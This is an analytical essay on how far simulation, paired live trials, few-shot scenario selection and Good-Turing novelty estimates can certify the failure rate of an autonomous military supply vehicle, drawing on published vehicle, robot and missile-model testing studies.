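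K is hard to justify because an enemy will choose situations that are rare in exercises and bad for the vehicle. The low-sun trick requires K = 100. If a situation never occurs in exercises, its share there is zero and no value of K is large enough. Against an enemy who could impose any situation on any mission, the only safe bound is the failure rate in the vehicle's worst situation. The vehicle fails in one in 50 meetings against a low sun, which is 200 times the limit.

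Limits on particular situations are easier to defend. Suppose engineers repair the trailer defect, and all failures other than those against a low sun add up to one in 100,000 missions. If w is the share of missions with a low-sun meeting, the vehicle meets its limit as long as

1/100,000 + w/50 ≤ 1/10,000

which gives w ≤ 0.0045, or about one mission in 220. An authority could write this condition into the certificate, and the army could keep to it by not sending vehicles toward a low sun, whatever the enemy does. It can set such a condition only for situations that somebody has already identified.

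## Do results from simulation hold on the track and the test range?

Weighting corrects for how often each situation occurs in an accelerated test, but it doesn't correct the simulated outcome of each situation. If the real vehicle would have behaved differently, the estimate is wrong no matter how many runs it is based on. Researchers measure this difference between simulated and physical behavior, called the sim-to-real gap, by running the same tests in simulation and in the physical world.

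In *Can combined virtual-real testing speed up autonomous vehicle testing?* (2025), Zhang, Xu and colleagues at Chang'an University compared fully real tests of automatic emergency braking with tests that put the real car in virtual scenarios. They ran four scenarios from China's 2024 safety rating for new cars at 30, 40 and 50 km/h, repeating each experiment 15 times. The car moved almost identically under both methods, and the time left before a collision when the brakes triggered did not differ significantly. Results from pure simulation did differ significantly from those of the real tests.

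A finding of "no significant difference" does not rule out a real difference. With 15 runs on each side, a comparison of one scenario at one speed has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about as large as the normal spread between runs. The close match in the car's motion is therefore the stronger part of the result.

The function was also very narrow. Emergency braking involves essentially one decision, and the study covered at most 12 combinations of scenario and speed. Once the brakes are on, the braking law determines the stopping distance. The result provides little evidence about whether the supply vehicle would recognize a person behind a metal sheet or choose a safe way around a broken-down truck.

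Zhang and colleagues report that virtual-real testing took about 40% to 70% less time than real tests. If that saving carried over to whole missions, the supply vehicle's 500-day trial would take 150 to 300 days. This is useful, but far smaller than the 1,000-fold to 100,000-fold increase in speed that Weiguo attributes to augmented reality in *An Augmented Reality-Based Proving Ground Vehicle-in-the-Loop Test Platform*. Gains that large are typical of accelerated tests, which skip uneventful driving. Replacing a physical obstacle with a virtual one saves only the work of setting it up.

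Chinese assessments of the technology vary. *Research progress in testing and evaluation technologies for autonomous driving* (Zhao, 2023), a review from the same university, rated the development of virtual simulation and digital twins as low and recommended accelerated testing that links virtual and real elements. *Decision technologies of simulation to reality for autonomous driving* (2024) claims that parallel systems markedly reduce the gap between simulation and reality. The braking study supports that claim for one simple function.

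### From simulated failures to a real collision

In an earlier experiment with a full-size car and a harder task, described in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested whether individual failures and passes in simulation recur on the track. They built a digital copy of part of a Californian test track. In their scenario, a car running the open-source driving program Apollo turns right while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian set out, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. They counted a run as unsafe if the centers of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 meters of each other.

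About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The team chose seven cases for the track, where a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

| Simulated result | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but with unsafe cases nearby | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with only safe cases nearby | 2 | 5 | 0 |

One of the five confirmed failures was a collision, which happened after Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. The simulator thus helped the team find real weaknesses. Of the 15 runs of scenarios that had passed in simulation, 14 were safe.

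Fifteen runs are too few to support a strong claim about passes. Even if they were a random sample, one unsafe run in 15 would be consistent with a true unsafe rate as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. The distances also varied widely. In one case, the car stayed 4.8 meters from the pedestrian in simulation and between 3.4 and 14.4 meters away on the track.

Fremont and colleagues then fed the conditions they had measured on the track into the simulator and ran each of four tests five more times. The simulated paths resembled the real ones but differed by 5 to 11 meters or seconds at the worst point. They concluded that their simulation was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

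The five simulated runs also differed from one another, although the simulator was deterministic. The variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator, and it was between a fifth and two-thirds as large as the difference between the simulated and real runs. A tester who runs each simulated case only once may therefore record a pass when the next run would fail.

### The same tests on small cars

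Full-size paired experiments are rare because they are expensive and hard to repeat. *DriveE2E* (2025), a simulated benchmark built from recordings of real intersections, includes no controlled comparison on the road because nobody can make road users behave the same way twice. Researchers therefore often use small cars on indoor tracks, where crashes cost little.

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, compared a 1:16 scale car with its digital twin. Three neural networks had to keep the car in its lane while software degraded the camera images with effects such as blur, noise and artificial fog. Simulation underestimated failures overall. The simulated car left the track and failed to return in 152 of 285 runs, compared with 191 of 285 for the physical car.

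Simulation overstated failures when Stocco and colleagues added patterns designed to mislead a network. One network failed in 8 of 12 simulated runs with these patterns but in none of the 12 physical runs. The researchers suggest that noise in real images weakened the attack. However, they had trained a separate network on images from each setting, so some of the differences may come from training rather than from the test environment.

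Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, avoided this problem by using the same two driving programs throughout. One was a neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands. The other located obstacles with a depth sensor and planned a path around them, with no learned perception. Both drove in pure simulation, in reality and in two mixed forms. In the first, a physical car drove on a real floor but received only simulated sensor data. In the second, called mixed reality, software inserted simulated objects into the car's real sensor data.

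Neither program failed on an easy course in any form of testing. The table shows failed runs in an unfamiliar room and on a harder course, which had obstacles on and just after a bend.

| Program and course | Reality | Pure simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth-sensor program, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
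| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Depth-sensor program, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

Simulation both underestimated and overestimated the same camera network. The network failed in simulation on a course that the real car completed every time, but passed in simulation in a room where the real car failed every time. Using a real car with simulated images did not improve the network's performance at all on the hard course.

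With so few runs, chance could explain some of the differences. If the depth-sensor program had the same failure rate in simulation and reality, a split as uneven as 0 failures in 8 runs against 4 in 8 would occur about 8% of the time. But when the team gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, all eight real runs succeeded. This is good evidence that the failures came from perception, which the simulation had made too easy.

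The two failures with a real car and simulated sensor data occurred at a different obstacle from the failures in the real tests. A tester who compared only failure rates would have counted them as partial agreement. Mixed reality reproduced the collisions where they occurred in the real tests, although the car left its lane at slightly different points.

These experiments used simple courses and a simulator that was not fully photorealistic, which may have exaggerated the gap. Lambertenghi and colleagues expect similar problems with full-size vehicles and industrial simulators, but to a different degree.

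### Where the gap comes from

*Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (Steimle, Weber and Maurer, 2021) points out that a simulation model includes only the attributes its developers or users considered relevant to its purpose. A simple model of a vehicle's motion may be adequate for one test and inadequate for another. Putting a real vehicle into simulated traffic replaces some of these models with real components but leaves others in place.

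Vehicle dynamics benefit most from using a physical car. In the small-car experiments, the simulated car traveled 30% too far under the same throttle commands, and its left turns were 45% too tight. These errors almost disappeared when the physical car replaced the simulated one, as expected, because the test then compared the car with itself. The correction holds only for the surface and load used in the test.

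Sensors are harder to test. In *Mixed Test Environment-based Vehicle-in-the-loop Validation*, the simulator sends virtual objects to the vehicle as finished perception results. This saves computing power but, as in the Michigan track tests, doesn't test whether the vehicle can recognize those objects. Weiguo criticizes this approach for leaving out how clutter, noise, temperature and weather affect sensors.

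Mixed reality keeps the real background and light, but software has to draw the virtual person. Lambertenghi and colleagues measured how well drawn obstacles lined up with real ones by dividing the area the two outlines shared by the total area they covered. One obstacle 40 centimeters ahead scored 0.81, while two obstacles side by side at 160 centimeters scored 0.29. A full-size test would need accurate placement at much greater distances. It would also have to reproduce glare around the person, or it would miss the supply vehicle's failures against a low sun.

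Another remedy is to use neural simulators, which use generative models to make simulated images look like photographs. Lambertenghi and colleagues consider them promising but warn that they can introduce artifacts and invented details, take more computing time and leave errors in vehicle dynamics uncorrected. An image that looks convincing to a person can still contain a shadow that a camera system wrongly detects as an obstacle.

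Timing errors arise because a driving program may respond faster on a workstation than on the vehicle's own computer. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) treats computing, scheduling and delay as a separate source of differences between simulation and reality. It recommends checking whether the ranking of competing systems reverses between the two, which would matter to an army choosing between two vehicles. Testing the real vehicle with its own computer removes much of this error but adds the delay in sending virtual traffic to it. At top speed, the supply vehicle would travel 37 centimeters during the 33-millisecond delay in the Michigan track tests. For emergency braking, Zhang and colleagues found that the delay in their system stayed well below what the test could tolerate.

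Even when the vehicle is real, the behavior of other agents is still simulated, so virtual pedestrians do only what someone modeled. Fremont's dummy was similarly limited because it moved in a straight line and started when someone triggered it by hand after a countdown. Live participants in virtual reality are also an imperfect substitute, because they may cross more cautiously than they would on a real street.

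Tests with a real vehicle include some factors that the model left out, but only those present at the test site. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, and suspected that the simulator misrepresented a slight uphill slope. A track test would have revealed the effect of the villager's roofing sheet only if it had included someone carrying such a sheet across the road.

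Researchers have worked more on reducing these errors than on finding out which ones change a test's verdict. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measured or tried to reduce the gap. Only 61 used more than one of four kinds of measure: sensor data, driving behavior, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. More realistic images are therefore weak evidence for a simulator until someone shows that they lead to the same passes and failures as real tests. The *VP-AutoTest* platform makes a similar check by comparing its results with real experiments to rate its own credibility. An authority would still want someone other than the platform's developers to choose the experiments.

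*Fail2Drive* (2026), a simulated benchmark for unfamiliar driving situations, uses pairs of routes that differ in one respect to test whether a driving program relies on unreliable patterns. A simulator can be useful for this even if its failure rates are wrong, and the paper does not argue that its results transfer directly to real vehicles.

### Why a wrong pass stays hidden

A simulated failure gives testers a specific scenario to repeat on the track. If the real vehicle fails too, the finding holds however poor the simulator was. Testers have no such reason to recheck a simulated pass, and nothing in the simulator's output distinguishes wrong passes from correct ones.

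In Fremont's experiment, about 26 of the 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. After half a day of preparation, a team of eight could complete around 25 track runs in another half day, so they could have tried nearly every simulated failure once. Trying each of the roughly 1,268 passes once would have taken about 50 half days. If one pass in 40 were wrong, the simulator would have missed about 32 failures, more than it had found.

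A single live run can confirm a simulated failure but can't rule it out. Fremont and colleagues took two cases that were unsafe in simulation to the track, and one of them was unsafe in two of its four runs. If a case fails in half of all live runs, a tester who runs it once has an even chance of dismissing the failure as a false alarm. Even with four runs, all of them would be safe one time in 16.

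In the one case that passed in simulation but went wrong on the track, the simulated car stayed 5.85 meters from the pedestrian and the real car came within 1.94 meters. The simulated distance was greater than in one of the two cases the team considered robustly safe, so a testing loop that sent only the simulated cases with the smallest distances to the track would probably have skipped this one. The team tried it because cases with similar parameters had failed.

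Stocco and colleagues proposed a different clue, the neural network's uncertainty during simulated passes. They suggest repeating only the more uncertain half of those passes on the physical car. The safety benefit depends on how many of the real failures lie in the untested half, which could include cases where the network is confident but wrong, such as mistaking a metal sheet for a wall.

Wrong passes also distort failure rates, and only evidence from outside the simulator can expose the error, however many simulations are run. Suppose the supply vehicle really fails in 1.5 of every 10,000 missions, but two-thirds of those failures involve dust that the simulated camera sees through. The simulator would show a rate of 0.5 in 10,000, half the limit. A million simulated missions would measure that rate with a standard error of about 14%, so the vehicle would appear to pass comfortably.

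### Learned pilots in real aircraft

Air combat provides the best-known military test of whether simulated training carries over to real flight. In 2020, a learned agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil in a simulator contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In December 2022, learned agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board, against simulated opponents. DARPA reported no major problems but some expected differences from the simulated results.

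By September 2023, an agent was flying the X-62A in close combat maneuvers against a crewed F-16. DARPA said the safety pilots never had to take over during these dogfights, but did not disclose who won. By then the program had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. These flights show that agents trained in simulation can control a real fighter, but the software used against the F-16 had changed substantially since the first flights. The results are better evidence for alternating between simulation and flight than for trusting a simulated result without flying.

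The public evidence from China is thinner. Press reports in 2023 described a contest in which a small uncrewed aircraft flown by a learned agent beat another controlled by a person on the ground. Such a win shows that enough of the training carried over to beat that opponent once, but not how often the agent would break a safety rule or whether a simulator would have predicted when.

Neither DARPA's announcements nor the Chinese press reports say how many simulated failures and passes recurred in flight. Without those counts, outsiders cannot tell whether the air-combat simulators were more reliable than the one Fremont and colleagues used for a car turning right.

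## How much do a few live trials add to many simulated ones?

Testers can compare live and simulated results from the same missions to judge how far to trust a simulator, and also to correct its estimated failure rate. For the correction, they run a small number of missions both ways and subtract the average simulated result from the average live one. They then add this difference to the average from a much larger number of simulation-only missions.

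### Correcting the simulator's average

Let Y be the live result of a mission and S its simulated result, each 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If testers run n missions both ways and N more only in simulation, they estimate the real failure rate as

estimate = (mean of S over the N simulated missions) + (mean of Y − S over the n paired missions)

The method is easiest to follow with an event more common than a collision, so suppose the supply vehicle sometimes stops for no reason. The army runs 100 missions live and reproduces each one in the simulator. The real vehicle stops needlessly on 30 missions and the simulated vehicle on 25, including 24 on which both stop, so the simulator's rate is 5 percentage points too low. If the simulated vehicle stops needlessly on 22% of 10,000 further missions, adding the 5 points gives a corrected estimate of 27%.

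This estimate is unbiased even if the simulator is poor, because the correction includes the simulator's average error. But the testers must choose the paired missions at random from the same distribution as the simulated ones. If they run live trials only in good weather, the correction will leave out the simulator's error in bad weather.

The variance of the estimate has two parts:

variance = Var(S)/N + Var(Y − S)/n

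More simulation reduces only the first part. In the example, the 100 live missions alone give a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Adding 10,000 simulated missions reduces it to 2.63 points, and adding a million reduces it to 2.60. That is about as precise as 310 live missions without simulation, and more simulation cannot improve on it.

Testers can do somewhat better by weighting the simulated results according to how well they predict the live ones. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give the variance for the best weight:

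variance = (1/n) × [1 − N/(N + n) × ρ²] × Var(Y)

Here ρ is the correlation between the paired results. It is 1 if the simulated results predict the live ones perfectly and 0 if they don't help at all. As N grows, the expression in brackets approaches 1 − ρ², so each live trial is worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) live trials without simulation. That is about 1.3 at a correlation of 0.5, 5.3 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.99.

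The formula needs the correlation between individual trials, but robotics papers often report a different one. *DREAM* (2026) gives correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 between simulated and real success rates on two robot tasks. Each data point is a whole control program, so these correlations show that the simulator ranks programs correctly, but not that it predicts which trials will fail. Simulated success rates were also mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below real ones. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) recommends that reports state whether any paired real trials exist, and how many.

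### Results with robot arms and recorded drives

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the correction to a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. They used 60 paired trials and up to 700 extra simulated ones to evaluate a program trained only on picking up a tomato. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72, and the extra simulations narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 18.7 to 16 percentage points. Matching that precision without the simulations would have required more live trials, so the method saved about a quarter of them.

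The variance formula suggests a saving of about half at that correlation. Badithela and colleagues use more cautious intervals that hold for small samples, which probably explains part of the difference. They warn that intervals based on an estimated variance can miss the true value more often than their stated confidence implies. In one of their checks, this problem grew worse as they added simulated trials.

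A second program had to pick up objects from four starting positions. The correlation between simulated and live results was 0.59, and the method reduced the number of live trials needed by about a fifth. When the team left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05, and simulation no longer helped. The simulator had correctly predicted that this position would be hard, but it did not predict which trials from the other three would go badly.

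In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report much larger gains on a delicate grasping task. They took three sets of 20 live trials for each of two programs. For one program, the three live estimates ranged from 55% to 75% success, and the correction reduced their standard deviation from 11.5 to 2.6 percentage points. For the other, the standard deviation fell from 5.8 to 2.9 points.

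A standard deviation from only three numbers is very uncertain. With success rates around 60%, the standard deviation across sets of 20 trials should be about 11 points, so the second program's 5.8 points was partly luck. The corrected estimates stayed close to the results of a larger live sample, which is better evidence that the method worked.

In driving, pairs can be easier to obtain because engineers can replay a recorded drive in a simulator. Luo and colleagues tested their method on driving data and a four-legged robot, and report lower variance throughout. They also train a program to predict the real result from the simulated result and features of the scene. This can raise the correlation considerably, but testers can't reuse the training pairs to calculate the estimate.

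The same rule applies to parallel testing. If engineers adjust the friction in the supply vehicle's simulator until it reproduces 20 stops on the track, they need new stops to measure the error that remains, because the simulator was fitted to the first 20.

### How Chinese testers check a missile model

In *Determination method of sample size for digital equipment performance evaluation* (2026), the Chinese military researchers Jia, Pan and Cheng study how many live trials the digital model of a tactical missile needs. For six of the model's outputs, they give minimums of 29, 21, 6, 9, 12 and 7.

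The two outputs that need the most trials each come with a pair of probabilities, 0.85 and 0.7 for the one that needs at least 29 trials, and 0.89 and 0.7 for the one that needs at least 21. In acceptance testing, such a pair usually gives a success rate that testers want to accept and a lower one they want to reject. The closer the two rates are, the more trials it takes to tell them apart. If testers allowed up to six failures in 29 trials, they would wrongly reject a success rate of 0.85 about 13% of the time and wrongly accept one of 0.7 about 19% of the time.

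Jia and colleagues also divide the trials among four kinds of test. For the first output, they list 7 trials of one kind and 28 of another. The total is 35, but the minimum is 29, so some kinds of test may count for less than a full live trial. Dong, He and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of firings in an earlier Chinese study, *Bayesian Sample Size Optimization Method for Integrated Test Design*, which uses prior information to choose the number of trials for missile accuracy.

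A validation method can also approve a bad model because it is too insensitive to detect the error. In *数字化试验仿真模型验证方法验证分辨率研究*, Ning (2025), an engineer at the China Huayin Ordnance Test Center, defines a method's "resolution" as the smallest difference between real and simulated data that makes it reject the model. Smaller differences fall into the method's blind zone.

Ning measures a method's resolution by generating artificial "real" data and a copy with a small added error, then checking whether the method can tell them apart. If it can't, he increases the error until it can. In one test with errors in both the mean and the variance, a method called probability association detected the error at 0.2, while three common methods detected it only at about 1.2. Two others, including the correlation coefficient, never detected it reliably.

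The correlation coefficient ignores constant errors. If a simulator places every missile exactly one meter too far left, its results still correlate perfectly with the real ones. The paired correction removes this error, but the error remains if testers use the correlation to approve the model and then rely on its results directly.

Ning derives the required resolution from the decision the model must support. His example is a missile fired at a target 2.3 meters square. If the missile's errors have no bias and a standard deviation of 0.7 meters in each direction, it hits about 81% of the time. To know the hit rate to within 5 percentage points, testers need a model accurate to about 0.05 meters, or about 0.1 meters for 10 points.

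He then applies the idea to a laser-guided anti-tank missile. The traditional simulation left out a misalignment between two axes, so it made the missile look too accurate. A virtual-real version included measured values of the misalignment. Both versions passed several common validation methods, but only the virtual-real version passed probability association. This supports both the virtual-real model and the warning about blind zones, although Ning had helped develop the method that performed best.

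He doesn't state how many live firings the comparison used, and that number also limits how small a model error the comparison can detect. With 29 firings, an estimate of a 0.7-meter standard deviation in one direction has a standard error of about 0.09 meters. Testers would therefore have trouble detecting a model error of 0.05 meters in that standard deviation, whichever validation method they chose.

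### What 29 live trials can support

Twenty-nine trials may be enough to tell a success rate of 85% from one of 70%, but they are too few to certify the supply vehicle, whose failure rate must not exceed 0.01%. Even if all 29 missions ended safely, the army could conclude from the zero-failure bound, with 95% confidence, only that the vehicle fails in fewer than about 10% of missions.

Now suppose the army adds simulated missions, and the correlation between simulated and live results is 0.9. The next table applies the variance formula from *Sim2Val*.

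| Extra simulated missions | Live missions that would give the same precision |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29 |
| 29 | 49 |
| 290 | 110 |
| 2,900 | 146 |
| 29,000 | 152 |
| Unlimited | 153 |

If this evidence is roughly equivalent to 153 missions without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate falls to about 2%, still nearly 200 times the allowed rate. The correlation between simulated and live results would have to be about 0.9995 for 29 live missions to provide as much evidence as the 29,956 that the certificate requires.

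In a larger trial, a correlation of 0.9 would still reduce the number of live missions the army needs from 29,956 to about 5,700. At 60 missions a day, the trial would take 95 days instead of 500.

But a correlation of 0.9 is a generous assumption for rare failures. If the real and simulated vehicles each fail once in 10,000 missions, a correlation that high means about nine in ten real failures also occur in the simulation of the same mission. In the earlier example of dust that the simulated camera sees through, the simulator reproduced only a third of the real failures. The correlation would then be about 0.58, and 29 live missions combined with simulation would be worth at most 44 live missions alone, even though every simulated failure also happened in the real mission.

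Badithela and colleagues think live and simulated results are unlikely to correlate highly when testers pair each live trial with one simulated run, score both only as pass or fail, and test a program that has a random element. They instead gave partial scores and averaged many simulated runs for each live result. Partial scoring is hard to apply to a dangerous failure on a supply mission.

Parallel testing may also lower the correlation as it succeeds. Engineers find and repair the failures that the simulator reproduces, so the failures that remain will tend to be those it misses. The simulator could therefore predict future failures poorly even if it predicted past ones very well.

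The 29 missions are also too few to estimate the correlation. A vehicle that fails once in 1,000 missions, ten times the limit, would have a 97% chance of completing all 29 safely. If the 29 simulated versions also ended safely, the live and simulated results would all match, so the correction and its estimated error would both be zero. The calculation would then return the simulator's own failure rate and understate its uncertainty.

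Unless the testers assume a correlation, the simulated missions don't tighten the upper bound on the real failure rate. Since all 29 pairs agree, the testers can be 95% confident that the real vehicle fails where the simulated one succeeds in less than about 10% of missions. The real failure rate is at most the simulated rate plus that share. Even if a million simulated missions ended safely, the bound would still be about 10%, the same as from the live missions alone. In Ning's terms, 29 pass-or-fail pairs have a blind zone about 1,000 times as wide as the supply vehicle's limit.

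Testers can learn more from each trial by measuring a quantity, such as the distance between the vehicle and a pedestrian. If the real distances closely match the simulated ones, the match is some evidence about failures nobody has seen. This method works best when failures develop gradually, as when a missile drifts off course. A failure confined to a narrow range of conditions, like the glare in the earlier example, gives no warning in these measurements.

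### Choosing the trials instead of sampling them

These calculations assume that testers draw the live missions at random, which is a poor way to choose a very small number of tests. In *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) instead choose 5, 10 or 20 scenarios that together represent all the others. The Tsinghua University team designed the method for outside testers and government bodies, which may be limited to fewer than 100 tests per vehicle.

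They start with several surrogate models that stand for the kinds of vehicle a tester might encounter. A neural network learns from these models which scenarios are similar, in the sense that one result is a good guide to the other. Each chosen scenario gets a weight w, the share of ordinary traffic it represents, and the estimated crash rate is

estimate = w₁ × result₁ + w₂ × result₂ + … + wₙ × resultₙ

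A trial's result is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. A crash in a scenario that represents 0.2% of traffic adds 0.2 percentage points to the estimated crash rate, so 20 trials can yield an estimate far below one in 20. A program then adjusts the set of scenarios to minimize the largest error across the surrogate models. Most of the chosen scenarios lie near the boundary between crashing and not crashing, where the surrogates' predictions differ.

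Li and colleagues tried this in simulation, with another car cutting in ahead of the tested vehicle. The table shows the average error as a share of the true crash rate.

| True crash rate | 5 scenarios | 10 scenarios | 20 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.297% | 24% | 20% | 13% |
| 0.142% | 42% | 27% | 14% |
| 0.066% | 35% | 31% | 23% |

Twenty scenarios drawn at random from ordinary traffic would give average errors of nearly 200%, because most such samples contain no crash. The group's earlier method, which used a definition of similarity designed by hand, had errors of 36% to 75% with ten scenarios. Choosing scenarios well can therefore make a small test far more informative.

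The conditions of this experiment favored the method, however. Scenarios varied only in the distance to the other car and the relative speed. The four surrogates and the three tested vehicles all used the same standard driver model with different settings, and none had a camera that could fail to detect something.

The method's guarantee also depends on the surrogates. If the tested vehicle behaves like some weighted mixture of them, the error can't exceed a limit known in advance. For one set of ten scenarios, this limit was 1.49 crashes in 10,000 cut-ins, and 1,000 simulated mixtures all stayed within it. If each mission includes one cut-in, this limit is larger than the failure rate the army allows the supply vehicle, even under these ideal conditions.

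Li and colleagues show that the possible error grows by two amounts for a vehicle outside the set. Choosing better scenarios can reduce one of them, but no choice of scenarios can change the other, which is the difference in crash rate between the vehicle and the mixture used to approximate it.

Few-shot testing could miss the supply vehicle's trailer defect for the same reason the accelerated test did. If every surrogate detects low trailers, a few easy tests will be used to represent the trailer scene too, and the estimate will leave out 3 failures in 10,000 missions.

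Few-shot testing is therefore most convincing when engineers can bound a function's possible behavior in advance. Emergency braking is a good candidate because vehicles differ mainly in when and how hard they brake. To test a learned camera system this way, engineers would need surrogates that make the same kinds of mistakes as the system. Testers would also need to know the operational distribution and withhold the chosen scenarios from developers.

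## Can testing bound the risk from situations nobody foresaw?

Few-shot testing, weighting and paired trials all depend on situations that somebody has described. The supply vehicle's designers never described a villager carrying a sheet of corrugated roofing, so these methods can't show how often such a situation would lead to a collision.

### What a simulator cannot sample

Suppose a factor z affects the real failure rate but is missing from the simulator. On the road z varies, and the overall failure rate is

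p = Σ P(z) × p(z)

Here P(z) is how often the factor takes the value z, and p(z) is the failure rate when it does. The simulator holds the factor at one value, z₀, such as "no metal sheet." Testers therefore measure only p(z₀), however many runs they make.

Two versions of the supply vehicle could both fail once in 100,000 missions when nobody is carrying a sheet, but differ when someone carries one across the road, which happens in one mission in 1,000. Version A always stops, while version B always hits the person. Version B's real failure rate is about one in 1,000, ten times the limit, while version A's is well within it. If the two behave identically without a sheet, the simulator produces the same results for both, however many times the testers run it. No statistical method can tell them apart without evidence from outside the simulator.

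This argument doesn't apply to live missions, but recordings of them help only if they contain the unforeseen factor. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) therefore distinguishes coverage from completeness. Scenarios can cover everything relevant in the recorded data even if the data lack relevant details of the operational domain, such as the paths of some road users.

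### What the rate of new discoveries shows

The best reply to the argument is that the rate of new discoveries in live missions says something about what remains. A team that still meets something new every day should expect more surprises than a team that has met nothing new for months. The statistician I. J. Good published a formula for this in 1953, based on work with Alan Turing. Testers sort n missions into types, count the types that occurred exactly once, and divide:

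chance that the next mission is of an unseen type ≈ (types seen once) / n

Suppose the army draws 10,000 missions at random from actual operations, and 50 mission types occur exactly once. The estimated chance that the next mission will be of a new type is 50/10,000, or 0.5%.

This works because the next mission is in almost the same position as each mission already recorded. Exactly 50 of the 10,000 recorded missions are of a type that doesn't occur among the other 9,999, so each of those 50 would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. With n recorded missions, a type with probability pᵢ adds pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ to the expected chance of novelty and pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected estimate, which is nearly the same for rare types. The testers don't need to know how many types exist.

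The estimate's standard error would be about 0.1 percentage points if another 25 types occurred exactly twice. That is small compared with 0.5%, but it is ten times the failure rate the army allows.

The chance that the next mission brings a new type of situation is especially hard to estimate when it is very small. Suppose one type has a one in 10,000 chance of occurring on each mission, and all the others are common. If the rare type has not appeared after 10,000 missions, the estimate is zero, but the true chance of something new is one in 10,000. If it has appeared exactly once, the estimate is one in 10,000, but the true chance is zero because every type has been seen. The estimate is almost exactly right on average, but one of these two errors occurs in about 74% of such 10,000-mission tests.

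*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves a general version of this difficulty. No method can reliably estimate the chance of novelty to within a chosen percentage of its true value unless it assumes something about how quickly the probabilities of rare types fall off. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, 2018) gives a simpler proof. The Good-Turing estimate reaches this accuracy if the probabilities fall off slowly, roughly as a power law, but not if they fall off geometrically.

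### A new situation is not necessarily a failure

Software testers have developed this idea further than vehicle testers. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats software testing as the discovery of species. An ecologist estimates how many beetle species remain undiscovered in a forest from the number caught only once. Similarly, a fuzzer, a program that feeds generated inputs to other software, finds new paths through the code and occasionally a bug.

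Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, set out how novelty relates to failure when testing has found no bugs:

chance of a bug ≤ chance of anything new ≤ expected number of new things

For example, the supply vehicle might meet a camel caravan for the first time and wait for it to pass. If no mission has failed so far, and the testers count a dangerous failure as a type of its own, the 0.5% chance of novelty is an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next mission fails. This limit is loose, because the zero-failure bound gives a limit of 0.03% after 10,000 failure-free missions.

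Lee and Böhme measured this looseness in four programs that contained bugs. On average, the Good-Turing estimate was about 125 to 3,600 times the actual chance of triggering a bug, depending on the program. Part of the excess arises because a single test can reveal many new things. In one of their illustrations, the hundredth run enters an unexplored part of the program and reaches more than 1,000 new elements. The formula then gives a probability of 10.21, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. Counting only the runs that contain something seen once gives 3%, because there are three such runs out of 100. This correction reduced the excess in the four programs to factors of about 40 to 350. Testers should count supply missions in the same way, since one mission might contain several new things.

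Novelty is more useful as one part of the failure rate:

failure rate = failures in familiar missions + (share of novel missions) × (chance of failure in a novel mission)

If 0.5% of missions are novel and the supply vehicle never fails in a familiar one, it must still fail in no more than one in 50 novel missions to meet its limit. It might manage this by stopping to ask for help whenever it meets something unfamiliar, but it won't stop if it mistakes an unfamiliar object for a familiar one, such as a metal sheet for a wall.

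The estimate also depends on how testers define the types. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good-Turing estimation to machine-learning systems in use, treats this definition as a key step. If the army sorts missions only into day and night, no type will occur just once, so the estimated novelty will be zero. If it records every detail, every mission will be unique, and the estimate will be 100%. A useful definition separates situations in which the vehicle might behave differently, but testers know only some of those situations. *Blind-Spot Mass* also sets a minimum number of observations for each type, because one or two hardly make a type familiar.

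Testers must also recognize a new type of situation when it appears. Böhme cites a study in which experts asked whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee were right only 60% of the time. The problem is worse if testers rely on the vehicle's own log, because the camera system would record the villager's metal sheet as part of a wall and the mission would look ordinary.

### Novelty in simulated and adaptive tests

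Testers can use ten thousand simulated missions to estimate the chance that the next one will be of a type they haven't seen. This chance falls toward zero as the runs continue because the simulator has fewer unseen types left to produce. The estimate can help testers decide when to stop, but it doesn't measure how much the simulator leaves out. Böhme compares this to a rain-forest survey that leaves out Madagascar and therefore misses every species found only there.

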